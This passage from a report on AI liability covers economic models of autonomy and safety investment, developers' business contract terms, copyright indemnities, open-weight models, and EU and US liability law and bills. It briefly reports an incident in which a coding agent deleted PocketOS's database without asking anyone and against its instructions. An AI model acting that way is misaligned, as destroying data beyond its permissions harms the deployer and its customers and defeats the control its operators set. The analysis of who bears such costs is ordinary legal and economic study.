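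If deployers can observe accuracy, however, deployer liability leads to the right level of investment as well as the right amount of checking, which agrees with Hay and Spier's result for users who can pay. Independent tests that customers trusted could therefore partly substitute for developer liability, as could a contract in which the developer promised to pay if harm occurred. De Chiara and colleagues leave such contracts out of their model, though they suggest that Microsoft's offer to protect customers from copyright claims may commit the company to avoiding infringement.

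### Autonomy when people cause the accidents

A developer can also respond to liability by changing how much its product does on its own. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) studies a system that handles some situations itself and hands the rest to a person, like a car that sometimes needs its driver to take over. People who rarely have to intervene stop paying attention, so they cause more harm when they do intervene.

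In the paper's worked example, a person has to intervene in 60% of situations with a low-autonomy system and 20% with a high-autonomy one. Each intervention takes user effort valued at 40. It also causes expected harm of 20 with the low-autonomy system and 30 with the high-autonomy one, whose user is less alert. The low-autonomy system costs 5 to develop and the high-autonomy one costs 25. High autonomy is slightly better for society, with a total expected cost of 39, compared with 41 for low autonomy and 50 for no AI.

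The developer charges the value of the effort each system saves, which is 16 for the low-autonomy system and 32 for the high-autonomy one. If users bear the harm, the developer earns 11 from the low-autonomy system and 7 from the high-autonomy one, so it builds the low-autonomy system. If the developer bears the harm, it expects to pay claims of 12 on the low-autonomy system and 6 on the high-autonomy one. It would then lose 1 on the low-autonomy system and earn 1 on the high-autonomy one, so moving liability from users to the developer leads it to build the more autonomous system.

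The example's result depends on the price the developer charges. A quarter of the users are naive, meaning that they overlook the harm their inattention can cause, so they value a system less than other users do when its developer will pay for that harm. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a liable developer could earn 2 from the high-autonomy system by charging 42 and selling only to the other users. On the same figures, however, it could earn 5.5 by charging those users 26 for the low-autonomy system. A developer willing to give up its naive customers would then choose low autonomy after all.

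Obidzinski and Oytana also build a general model in which the developer can choose any degree of autonomy, and they again find that a larger share of liability can lead it to invest more in autonomy. They warn that this may price some users out of the market, and that in extreme cases the developer may abandon the product.

### Autonomy when the system causes the accidents

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find that liability can instead reduce autonomy. They also study products that share control between a person and an AI system, such as self-driving vehicles, but in their model the AI can cause accidents of its own. Developers may then make products more autonomous than is good for society. Raising liability for the AI's ordinary accidents above the harm they do can reduce this excess, and society can be better off even if research and development suffers.

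The two results are compatible. Suppose an AI system handles a share π of all situations, and the developer is liable for everything that goes wrong. If the expected claims are *L*<sub>AI</sub> in a situation the system handles and *L*<sub>person</sub> in one that a person handles, the developer expects to pay

π*L*<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − π)*L*<sub>person</sub>.

Obidzinski and Oytana set *L*<sub>AI</sub> to zero because harm in their model arises only when a person intervenes. More autonomy therefore means fewer interventions and, in their example, lower claims despite the person's inattention. In Chen and Hua's model, the AI's own failures also cost money, and autonomy becomes less attractive as courts award higher damages for them.

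Accidents with AI agents mostly seem to resemble Chen and Hua's case. For example, an agent deleted PocketOS's database without asking anyone. An accident in which a driver looks up too late when the car hands back control is closer to Obidzinski and Oytana's case.

The same formula applies to a deployer that is liable for the mistakes of both its staff and its agents. It will pay less for autonomy if agents cause more expensive accidents than the employees they replace, and more if they cause less expensive ones. Liability on deployers therefore does not inherently encourage the use of tools over agents, and it would encourage the use of agents for a task if they became safer than people at it.

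The law may also divide liability according to who was in control at the time. *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a robot that can run autonomously or under human control. The manufacturer is liable for accidents that happen in autonomous mode, and the user is liable for those that happen under human control. The manufacturer's research increases the share of situations in which the robot can run by itself, so this model deals with research into autonomy more directly than the others do.

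Langlais and Li compare strict liability with negligence. In their model, the manufacturer's marginal benefit from research into autonomy is

*Q* × [(1 − *v*) + (*C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub>)],

where *Q* is the number of robots sold. The autonomous mode is worth 1 to every user, and *v* is what the human-driven mode is worth to the buyer who is only just willing to pay for a robot. *C*<sub>H</sub> is what users expect to spend on care and claims in human-driven mode, and *C*<sub>M</sub> is the manufacturer's equivalent in autonomous mode.

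Strict liability on the manufacturer raises *C*<sub>M</sub>. Each additional situation the robot handles alone then brings more claims, so the manufacturer does less research into autonomy. Strict liability on users raises *C*<sub>H</sub>, which has two opposing effects. The robot becomes more expensive to own, so fewer people buy one and research earns the manufacturer less. But those who do buy one gain more from letting the robot take over, because they are not liable while it is in control. Langlais and Li find that user liability reduces research when the market is small and increases it when the market is large enough.

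Strict liability on users could speed up research into autonomy if it covers only what people do, because users could then avoid liability by giving the machine more to do. Moffatt's case suggests that businesses can't count on this, since they may be liable for their agents' actions as well as their employees'.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models deal with ordinary accidents. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay in full. Chen and Hua include an extreme risk, with harm so large that full liability is impractical. They find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research that reduces the AI's general risk, but not of research aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can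 work better than liability.

The models also barely cover competition between developers. De Chiara et al. and Laufer et al. both assume a single developer. Tsoy sketches a market with several developers, in which deployers find it costly to switch. The threat of losing customers there lowers the fees developers can charge but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. A deployer that switched to an open-weight model, which it could download and run itself, would have to do any additional safety training on its own.

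Competition could matter more for research into possible harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms. When several firms race for the same market, each spends less on investigating harms than a monopolist would, because that spending makes it more likely to lose. The chance that at least one firm discovers a harm can still be higher than under a monopoly. If a monopolist had a 40% chance of discovering a harm and two rivals each had an independent 30% chance, at least one rival would discover it 51% of the time. Figueroa and colleagues expect this when luck largely decides who wins, since a firm then loses less by diverting resources from the race. However, the firms in their model respond to fines and bans by a regulator, not to claims from customers.

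No developer in these models chooses between research programmes, which is their largest omission for predicting research. A developer can spend more or less on safety data, accuracy or autonomy for one line of products, and Figueroa and colleagues add a choice between building the product and studying its harms. When liability reduces research into autonomy in Langlais and Li's model, the manufacturer simply spends less. An actual developer could put the money into narrow tools, but it could also put it into a larger general-purpose model, which might later turn out to be a better agent.

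## What AI developers' contracts leave with deployers

The standard business contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft leave most of the cost of an agent's mistakes with the customer. A deployer that has compensated a victim can usually recover at most a year's fees from the developer, and may have no claim at all. Copyright is the main exception, because all four companies have promised to protect business customers against claims that AI output infringes it.

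### The standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas finds that the 1 January 2026 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses has the same liability cap, exclusion of indirect losses and intellectual-property indemnity that OpenAI used in May 2025. OpenAI covers agents separately in its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November. Google Cloud changed its service-specific terms as recently as July 2026, and ConductAtlas detected a change to its main terms in October.

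| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a customer can recover | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data | Consequential losses |
| Promise about quality | Services work essentially as documented (May 2025 version) | None | No promise that AI output is accurate |
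| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Its applications and content, and use that breaks the agreement | Its inputs and data, and use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Its applications, content and users |
| Agents | Customer is responsible for their actions, oversight and payments | No specific clause | Restrictions on use extend to agents |

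Microsoft follows the same pattern, according to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*. The company makes users responsible for how they use the output of Copilot, its AI assistant, and does not guarantee that the output is accurate or suitable for making decisions. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, told Barry that these terms come from ordinary business software, whose buyers have accepted them for decades.

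Figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts for fairness, partly support Barnwell. Mack published them in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (2025), through CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. AI vendors capped their own liability in 88% of contracts, compared with 81% of online software contracts in general. But only 17% of the AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of online software contracts. A third of the AI contracts covered customers against outsiders' intellectual-property claims.

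Mack calls the AI contracts a sampling but doesn't say how many there were or how TermScout chose them. If there were 50, the margin of error on the 88% would be about nine points either way, so the difference in caps could be chance. The difference in warranties is probably too large to be chance. The figures also don't reflect the size of the caps, so a cap of ten years' fees counts the same as a cap of one month's.

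The low figure for intellectual property suggests that many smaller vendors offer less protection than the four big developers do. A deployer that buys an agent from a small vendor may therefore have no protection against copyright claims, even if the developer of the underlying model gives the vendor some.

### Getting past the small print

To recover money from a developer, a deployer must show that the developer broke a promise or was careless. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they are free of errors. OpenAI's promise that its services will work as documented is of limited use if the documentation warns that agents make mistakes, because an agent that makes one is behaving as described.

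The contract must also allow the deployer to recover the kind of loss it suffered. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, points out that agents are likely to cause the kinds of loss that technology contracts exclude, such as lost revenue after a pricing error or lost data after a coding agent deletes a database. If PocketOS had bought its agent directly from Anthropic on standard terms, the exclusions would probably have ruled out most of its losses before the cap mattered. But PocketOS used Cursor's product, so it would ordinarily have had to claim against Cursor, which would then have needed its own claim against Anthropic.

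OpenAI's May 2025 agreement removes its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception. However, both contracts limit liability only as far as the law permits, and some laws void such limits.

The contracts can also move costs from the developer to the deployer. If someone harmed by a customer's application sues OpenAI, the agreement requires the customer to defend OpenAI and pay the damages, and the 12-month cap does not apply. ConductAtlas describes a similar obligation in Google Cloud's terms, also outside the cap. Anthropic's narrower version covers claims involving the customer's inputs and data or a breach of Anthropic's rules. A law that let victims sue developers directly would therefore not guarantee that developers bore the cost, because they could pass it on to any deployer able to pay.

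### Responsibility for an agent's actions

OpenAI's terms are the most explicit about agents. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and they must supervise it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. They are responsible for the actions it takes on their behalf, including anything it buys. A change log kept by ConductAtlas suggests that OpenAI added this clause after 11 September 2026.

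There is a good argument for making deployers responsible for the permissions they grant, because they can limit those permissions more easily than anyone else, as PocketOS could have done. But PocketOS's agent also disobeyed its instructions, and OpenAI's clause makes no exception for agents that do that. A customer might argue that such an agent was no longer acting on the customer's behalf, but would usually have to make that argument to an arbitrator rather than a court under OpenAI's agreement.

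Google's terms define AI agents as systems that perform tasks for the customer "in a supervised or autonomous manner". Since the October change, the terms have barred customers from using these agents for high-risk activities. Such a ban reduces the developer's exposure to liability without changing the agent, and it costs much less than new research.

Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output, though they do not mention agents. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that Anthropic was adding a section on agents to its Usage Policy from 15 September 2025. Customers who break that policy must cover any resulting claims against Anthropic.

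### What a capped claim returns to the developer

Suppose an agent causes a $5 million loss for a deployer that pays the developer $200,000 a year in fees. If their contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees, the developer pays at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss, and the deployer bears at least $4.8 million. If the deployer had only a one-in-four chance of proving its case, its expected recovery would be at most $50,000, or 1% of the loss.

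Customers who spend less can recover a smaller share. A small firm that pays $2,400 a year for a coding agent could recover at most 0.05% of the same loss. For products still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excludes all liability for such products. A developer can therefore release a new kind of agent as a preview and bear almost none of the resulting losses during the period when its failures are least understood.

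The developer has more to lose when one flaw affects many customers at once. If 1,000 deployers like the one in the example each lost $5 million, the developer could owe up to $200 million. That is still 4% of the total loss, but it equals a year's revenue from those customers. A fault in the underlying model could plausibly affect many customers at once, because they use the same model.

Deployer liability can also reduce what customers will pay. If the deployer thinks the $5 million loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, it expects to lose $50,000 a year and to recover at most $2,000 of that from the developer. The agent is then worth at least $48,000 a year less to the deployer, almost a quarter of the fee, than one that never caused such a loss. In the simple model of a sale, the developer would have to cut its price by the same amount, so the cap would save it nothing.

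That result depends on informed deployers who can bargain. But Anthropic's standard customers pay the rates on a public price list, so a deployer worried about liability can only buy less or buy elsewhere. The developer would notice a change in sales but might not know whether liability, quality or price had caused it.

### What large customers can negotiate

The largest customers use the published terms as a starting point for negotiation. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, and both OpenAI and Anthropic send disputes to arbitration, which is normally private, so outsiders cannot see how often developers agree to higher liability caps or how much they have paid under them. Law firms know more, but they earn money from negotiating these contracts and so have a reason to emphasise the need for negotiation.

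Clifford Chance advises that customers may obtain higher caps, wider indemnities and rights to audit an agent if the system is expensive or custom-built, or if they already buy other products from the supplier. Customers may be unable to negotiate terms for an off-the-shelf agent. The firm expects suppliers to concede more over time, as they did with online software. In the $5 million example, a cap of five times the annual fees would raise the developer's maximum share from 4% to 20%.

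Clifford Chance also recommends asking for access to an agent's logs and the ability to stop it in real time. If enough customers insisted on these terms, developers would have a reason to build agents that record their decisions and respond reliably to a stop command. Developers could make this investment in safety even if liability caps stayed where they are.

Many large companies hire an integrator, often a consultancy, to build agents into their systems. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends that whoever controls a decision generally bear more of the risk from it. It also describes "super caps", higher liability limits for particular kinds of loss. But the integrator's fees may be small compared with the harm an agent could do, and Mayer Brown thinks neither side can model that risk well.

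Integrators also resist guaranteeing models they do not control. Because AI providers' indemnities are narrow and come with many conditions, Mayer Brown advises the customer and the integrator to settle who absorbs or insures the remaining risk. A customer that negotiates well may therefore shift its losses to the integrator without changing the developer's position.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026) describes similar bargaining with vendors that use AI to produce software, reports or other work for clients. Sophisticated customers increasingly ask for testing, measurable accuracy and points at which a person must check the work. Vendors reply that unlimited liability for AI errors is hard to reconcile with their fees. The firm finds no settled practice, and broad disclaimers remain common for standard AI products. None of the three firms describes a developer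 agreeing to accept liability for whatever its agents do.

Customers may not be pressing hard for better terms. Barry reports that large financial institutions have enough buying power to demand an accuracy warranty, partial cover for serious errors and disclosure of known problems, but that most do not use that power. Some may not have noticed the risk, and others may have chosen a lower price instead, a trade-off that Clifford Chance also mentions.

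### The copyright exception

When businesses began using generative AI, many worried that its output would reproduce someone else's work and that the owner would sue them. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued over Copilot's output and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they had used the product's built-in filters. By the end of the year, companies including Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had made similar promises, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* records that Anthropic's promise took effect on 1 January 2024 for customers of its API, the interface through which software uses its models.

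These promises are much more generous than the rest of the contracts. If someone claims that a customer's paid use of Anthropic's services, the resulting output or the data used to train its models infringes intellectual property, Anthropic runs the defence and pays the judgment or any settlement it has approved, with no cap. OpenAI's indemnity for output also has no cap, and the May 2025 agreement prevents OpenAI from materially weakening it without the customer's written consent. Google Cloud gives one indemnity for its training data and another for output.

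The conditions exclude many cases, however. OpenAI will not pay if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features;
- changed the output or combined it with products from elsewhere;
- had no right to use the material it put in;
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in business; or
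- received the infringing output from a third party's content.

Google Cloud has similar conditions and also withdraws cover if the customer keeps using the output after the rights holder complains. The exclusion for changed output could matter because businesses often edit what an AI system gives them.

The promises probably had some effect on product design. A developer that pays for infringing output has a reason to build filters that catch it, and a customer that could lose its cover by turning them off has a reason to leave them on. Building such filters is a safety investment, much as De Chiara and colleagues suggested, and does not require a different kind of AI system.

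The effect on training data is harder to establish. Adobe had already trained its image generator Firefly mainly on licensed stock images and public-domain work before it offered businesses an indemnity, so its choice of data may have made the indemnity affordable. Other developers have been sued directly, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer facing claims of that size would have reason to change how it obtained data even if it had not indemnified its customers.

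Developers have also limited their risk by excluding some products from their indemnities. OpenAI's indemnities do not cover Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, or products in testing, so customers who use them take the risk. An earlier version of OpenAI's contract, the *Business Terms*, expressly covered claims about training data, but the May 2025 agreement refers only to claims that the services infringe. That wording may still cover training data, but a customer would have to argue that it does.

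### Why no similar promise covers agents' actions

Google Cloud (2026) included products for building agents in its April list of services covered by a copyright indemnity. The indemnity could therefore protect a deployer whose agent copied a photograph into an advertisement, but it would not protect one whose agent deleted a customer's records.

One explanation is that developers control the training data behind a copyright claim, whereas deployers control which systems an agent can reach. But customers also influence copyright risk through what they ask for, and developers handled that by attaching conditions to their promises to cover copyright claims. A developer could similarly cover deletions by an agent that ignored clear instructions, provided the deployer had kept separate backups and left an approval step switched on. Such a promise would encourage deployers to use less autonomous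 settings, much as the copyright promises encourage them to use filters.

Agent accidents may also be harder to price than copyright claims. Many copyright claims raise the same legal questions, and a developer has its own reason to fight them, since a customer's defeat could hurt the developer in later cases. Agent accidents vary much more, and their cost depends on the deployer's business. If the developer charged every deployer the same price for cover, it would appeal most to the riskiest ones, as in Hay and Spier's example. But the developer could exclude certain uses or limit cover to an amount such as $1 million per customer, so these problems do not explain why it offers no cover at all for agent accidents.

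Weak demand is probably a larger part of the explanation. In 2023 developers wanted to reassure businesses that were hesitating over copyright, and once one large company made a promise, its rivals had a reason to match it. Agents have so far sold without a comparable promise about their actions. Barnwell expects many companies to keep selling agents on terms that leave most of the risk with customers "for a time". Others Barry interviewed think insurers or a first major court verdict will force a change. The copyright promises spread within months, so developers could probably change their terms quickly if they lost enough sales.

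### Open-weight models

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model usually has no supplier to claim against. Many developers release such models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, standard software licences that exclude warranties and the author's liability as far as the law allows. The deployer also pays no fees, so under a liability cap of 12 months' fees it could recover nothing.

Using a model through a cloud company does not necessarily give a deployer more protection. Google Cloud disclaims all liability for models it offers under separate terms, such as an open-source licence, and its indemnities do not cover them. Its indemnity for output also excludes models that Google itself trained and released openly.

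Liability has little effect on the price of these models because they are already free. If a deployer stops using one, the developer loses no revenue unless the deployer was also paying it for hosting or support. The developer may still care about its reputation or about attracting users to its paid products, but these are much weaker incentives than a legal claim or a lost sale.

US businesses increasingly use open-weight models from China. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer-service agent. Even if a US deployer won a claim against a Chinese developer in an American court, the judgment would often be difficult to enforce in China. If the deployer ran the model on its own computers, it would probably bear the whole loss.

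Free models also make it harder for other developers to offer better terms. A developer that took on liability for its agents' actions would have to recover the cost from its customers, and some might switch to a free model and accept the risk. Others might pay more for the protection. At present, though, the standard contracts for paid models protect deployers mainly against copyright claims, so a deployer worried about what an agent might do has little contractual reason to prefer a paid model.

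## What the law lets deployers recover from developers

A deployer with few rights under its contract with a developer may still have rights under the general law. When two companies are both responsible for an injury, the one that paid the victim often has a right, called recourse, to recover some or all of the money from the other. A deployer could use this right to recover costs from a developer that never agreed to accept them, but usually only if the developer was also liable to the victim. The companies can often exclude the right by contract.

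### The EU's new rules on defective products

The largest change is in Europe. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

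The directive makes manufacturers liable, and some deployers count as manufacturers. A business is a manufacturer if it develops a product, even purely for its own use, or if it puts its own name on a product that someone else made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that, under the directive, companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. A business that only uses a finished agent under the supplier's name is not a manufacturer, so its victims would have to sue it under national negligence or contract law, which the directive leaves in place.

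The developer is also a manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble puts developers of AI systems in that category. When a deployer builds an agent on a developer's model, the model is a component, and the developer is liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. It could argue, for example, that the agent was dangerous only because the deployer had connected it to a payment system without an approval step.

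When both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect in full from one if the other is insolvent or hard to reach. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer. A European business that imports a Chinese or American system might therefore have to pay the victim first and then pursue the developer abroad. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if the supplier provides it outside any commercial activity, so a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may still be liable for it.

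To help victims prove their case, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. An agent deleting files it was told to keep might well count as such a malfunction. A developer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is harder than proving that its own tests missed it. A developer that keeps control of its software remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, which gives it a reason to keep fixing an agent after release.

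### Most business losses fall outside the directive

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes data used professionally and property that the owner uses only for professional purposes.

| Accident | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent running a building's heating injures a tenant | Yes | Personal injury |
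| An agent wipes a customer's family photographs | Yes | Private data |
| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No | The claimant is a company and the data are professional |
| A chatbot misstates a fare and the customer overpays | No | The customer lost only money |

PocketOS, the car-rental businesses that relied on it and Jake Moffatt could therefore have recovered nothing under the directive. Most of the accidents that worry business users of agents, such as deleted records and wrong prices, resemble the cases in the last two rows of the table. The new rules will matter more for agents that control physical equipment or advise people about their health.

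Even where the directive applies, national law decides how much a company that has compensated the victim can recover from the other liable companies. The directive stops contracts from limiting what the injured person can claim, but it has no general rule against limiting claims between businesses. A developer may therefore still be able to enforce a contract that caps a deployer's recovery at 12 months' fees.

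EU law expressly upholds one type of waiver. If a manufacturer agreed to give up its recourse against a small software company that supplied a defective component, it cannot recover from that company after an accident. A company generally counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Many start-ups that sell agents would qualify, but the leading developers are far too large.

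A deployer that is not a manufacturer has no right of recourse under the directive, but it may be able to pay the victim and then sue the developer in the victim's place. The directive lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights, by law or by contract, bring that person's claim. The developer would presumably argue that the deployer had already agreed to a liability cap, and no court has yet decided under the new rules whether such a cap would limit the claim.

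Many national parliaments are late in turning the directive into domestic law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German bill, as the Bundestag published it, covers software regardless of how a supplier provides it, which matters for models that customers can use only over the internet.

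The national laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. Finland and Sweden have also proposed to make it easier for claimants to rely on a presumption when technical complexity makes proof difficult. Developers may therefore face more claims over the same model in some countries than in others.

### The AI Act's separate duties

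The EU's AI Act divides safety duties between developers and deployers and leaves compensation to other laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates the act's "providers" with the developers of AI systems and its "deployers" with their users. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks, document the system and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

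These duties could affect who pays. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A victim could therefore more easily sue a provider that left out a required oversight feature, and a deployer could then more easily seek reimbursement from that provider. If the deployer failed to supervise the system, the developer would have a stronger case for paying less.

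The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and changed when companies must meet its high-risk duties. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Many business agents will never be high-risk under the act, because that category depends mainly on a system's purpose and hardly at all on how independently it acts.

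The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over careless use or development of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes a presumption the EU considered, under which a victim who proved fault and harm would not have had to prove that the fault caused the harm. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, which one of them wants to extend to testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), also favours new rules. The withdrawn directive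 dealt with victims' claims, so reviving it would not by itself settle how companies divide the compensation between them.

### Recourse in the United States

Deployers have less certainty under American law because it is unclear when a developer is liable. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a service or a product, which could be subject to stricter rules.

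A deployer that has paid more than its share can usually claim contribution, a payment towards the damages, from a developer that was also liable to the victim. A deployer that did nothing wrong may be able to recover everything. But many states have limited joint and several liability, so that each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. A deployer in those states pays less and has less to recover.

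Contracts can block or limit either claim. If a deployer sued OpenAI for contribution, for instance, OpenAI could argue that the deployer had agreed in its contract to bear that cost, or that the 12-month cap applied. A court might read those clauses narrowly, but the deployer would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

The economic-loss rule is a bigger obstacle. It generally prevents people from suing in tort when they have lost money but suffered no injury or damage to property other than the product. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about faulty ship turbines. It held that a commercial buyer must rely on its contract when a product damages only itself. State courts widely follow the same principle. A deployer whose agent sets the wrong prices could therefore usually sue only under its contract with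 the developer, and the exclusions in that contract probably rule out the claim.

The rule can also leave a deployer to pay alone. In an American case like Moffatt's, a software supplier would probably owe the customer nothing, so the deployer could not claim contribution from it. In Ramakrishnan's more extreme example, a sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless, and existing negligence law would give the consumer no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. A deployer that compensated the consumer could then have a claim against the developer.

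Some states protect businesses that sell defective products made by others. Texas requires a manufacturer to indemnify a seller for its losses in a product liability case, including legal fees, unless the seller's own negligence or other misconduct caused the loss. Arizona has a similar law. The Texas duty applies in addition to anything in the contract, so it avoids one of the deployer's main difficulties.

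These laws would help only some deployers. The Texas statute covers claims over injury, death and property damage, and software would have to count as a product. The deployer would also have to be a seller. In *Fresh Coat v. K-2* (2010), the Texas Supreme Court held that a contractor that supplied and installed synthetic stucco was a seller even though it also provided a service. A software company that resells an agent might qualify on that reasoning, but an airline that uses one to answer customers' questions probably would not, because it sells flights rather than the agent.

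California's AB 316, which prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, does not determine which company should pay. A defendant can still present evidence that another company was at fault, so a deployer and a developer can each blame the other. Srinivasan argues that dividing the fault becomes very difficult when one company's agent passes work to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third. The deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of each handover and a verifiable identity for every agent, because without them courts have no evidence for dividing the fault.

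Colorado instead passed a law in 2024 that gave developers and deployers of high-risk systems separate duties to prevent discrimination. The law left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so it created no damages for the companies to divide. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026 so they could rework it. Developers may be more directly liable under older discrimination statutes, a theory that a federal court accepted at an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday*.

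### Bills that would stop developers from passing the cost on

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill for state legislatures. According to its findings, frontier developers routinely use business contracts to shift liability to companies with little ability to test or safeguard the models. The bill would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid this by proving that someone else's unforeseeable alteration of the model caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not be enough.

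Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, and the company that paid could seek contribution from the others. Courts would divide the cost according to what each company contributed to the harm and the defect, how close its actions were to the harm, and how much information it had about the model's risks. This last factor will often count against the developer.

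The bill would also void any clause that makes another company in the chain cover a frontier developer's liability under the act, including the promises that developers currently require from their customers. It would void terms that waive or limit claims under the act, or that set in advance where the parties must bring them. This would probably remove the 12-month cap too, if courts treated a deployer's contribution claim as a claim under the act. A state might not succeed in voiding arbitration agreements, because federal law strongly protects them.

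The ban on indemnities applies in only one direction, so a developer could still agree to indemnify its customers. The bill relies on each state's existing product liability law and does not define "harm". If an agent deleted its deployer's records, the deployer might still be able to recover only under its contract, unless the state changed its rule on economic losses.

The Future of Life Institute's bill excludes narrow models, which a developer builds for one clearly defined job and which do only that job, in a restricted setting. This exclusion is the part of the bill most relevant to research direction. A developer could not qualify by putting a general-purpose model inside a simple drafting tool, because it did not design the model for that task alone. It would have to build a narrow model, which is a research decision. But the exclusion rewards narrowness, even in agents. A specialised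 system that balanced an electricity grid without human approval might qualify, while a general model that only answered questions might not.

The bill also makes autonomy relevant to whether a model is defective, because courts would consider whether its controls suited its level of independence. A model working interactively with a person might need approval for each action, whereas one under looser supervision might need live monitoring and a way for someone to step in. For fully autonomous models, the bill describes controls only "within bounded domains", which suggests that a developer would find it harder to defend an agent with no clear limits on where it could act. A control that nobody could realistically use would not protect the developer from liability. Most of these requirements would lead to better controls on agents, and a developer could meet them without abandoning agents.

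Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Ramakrishnan says it would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability principles. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability to deployers. It covers AI systems in general, with no exemption for narrow ones, so it gives developers less reason than the model bill does to build narrower systems.

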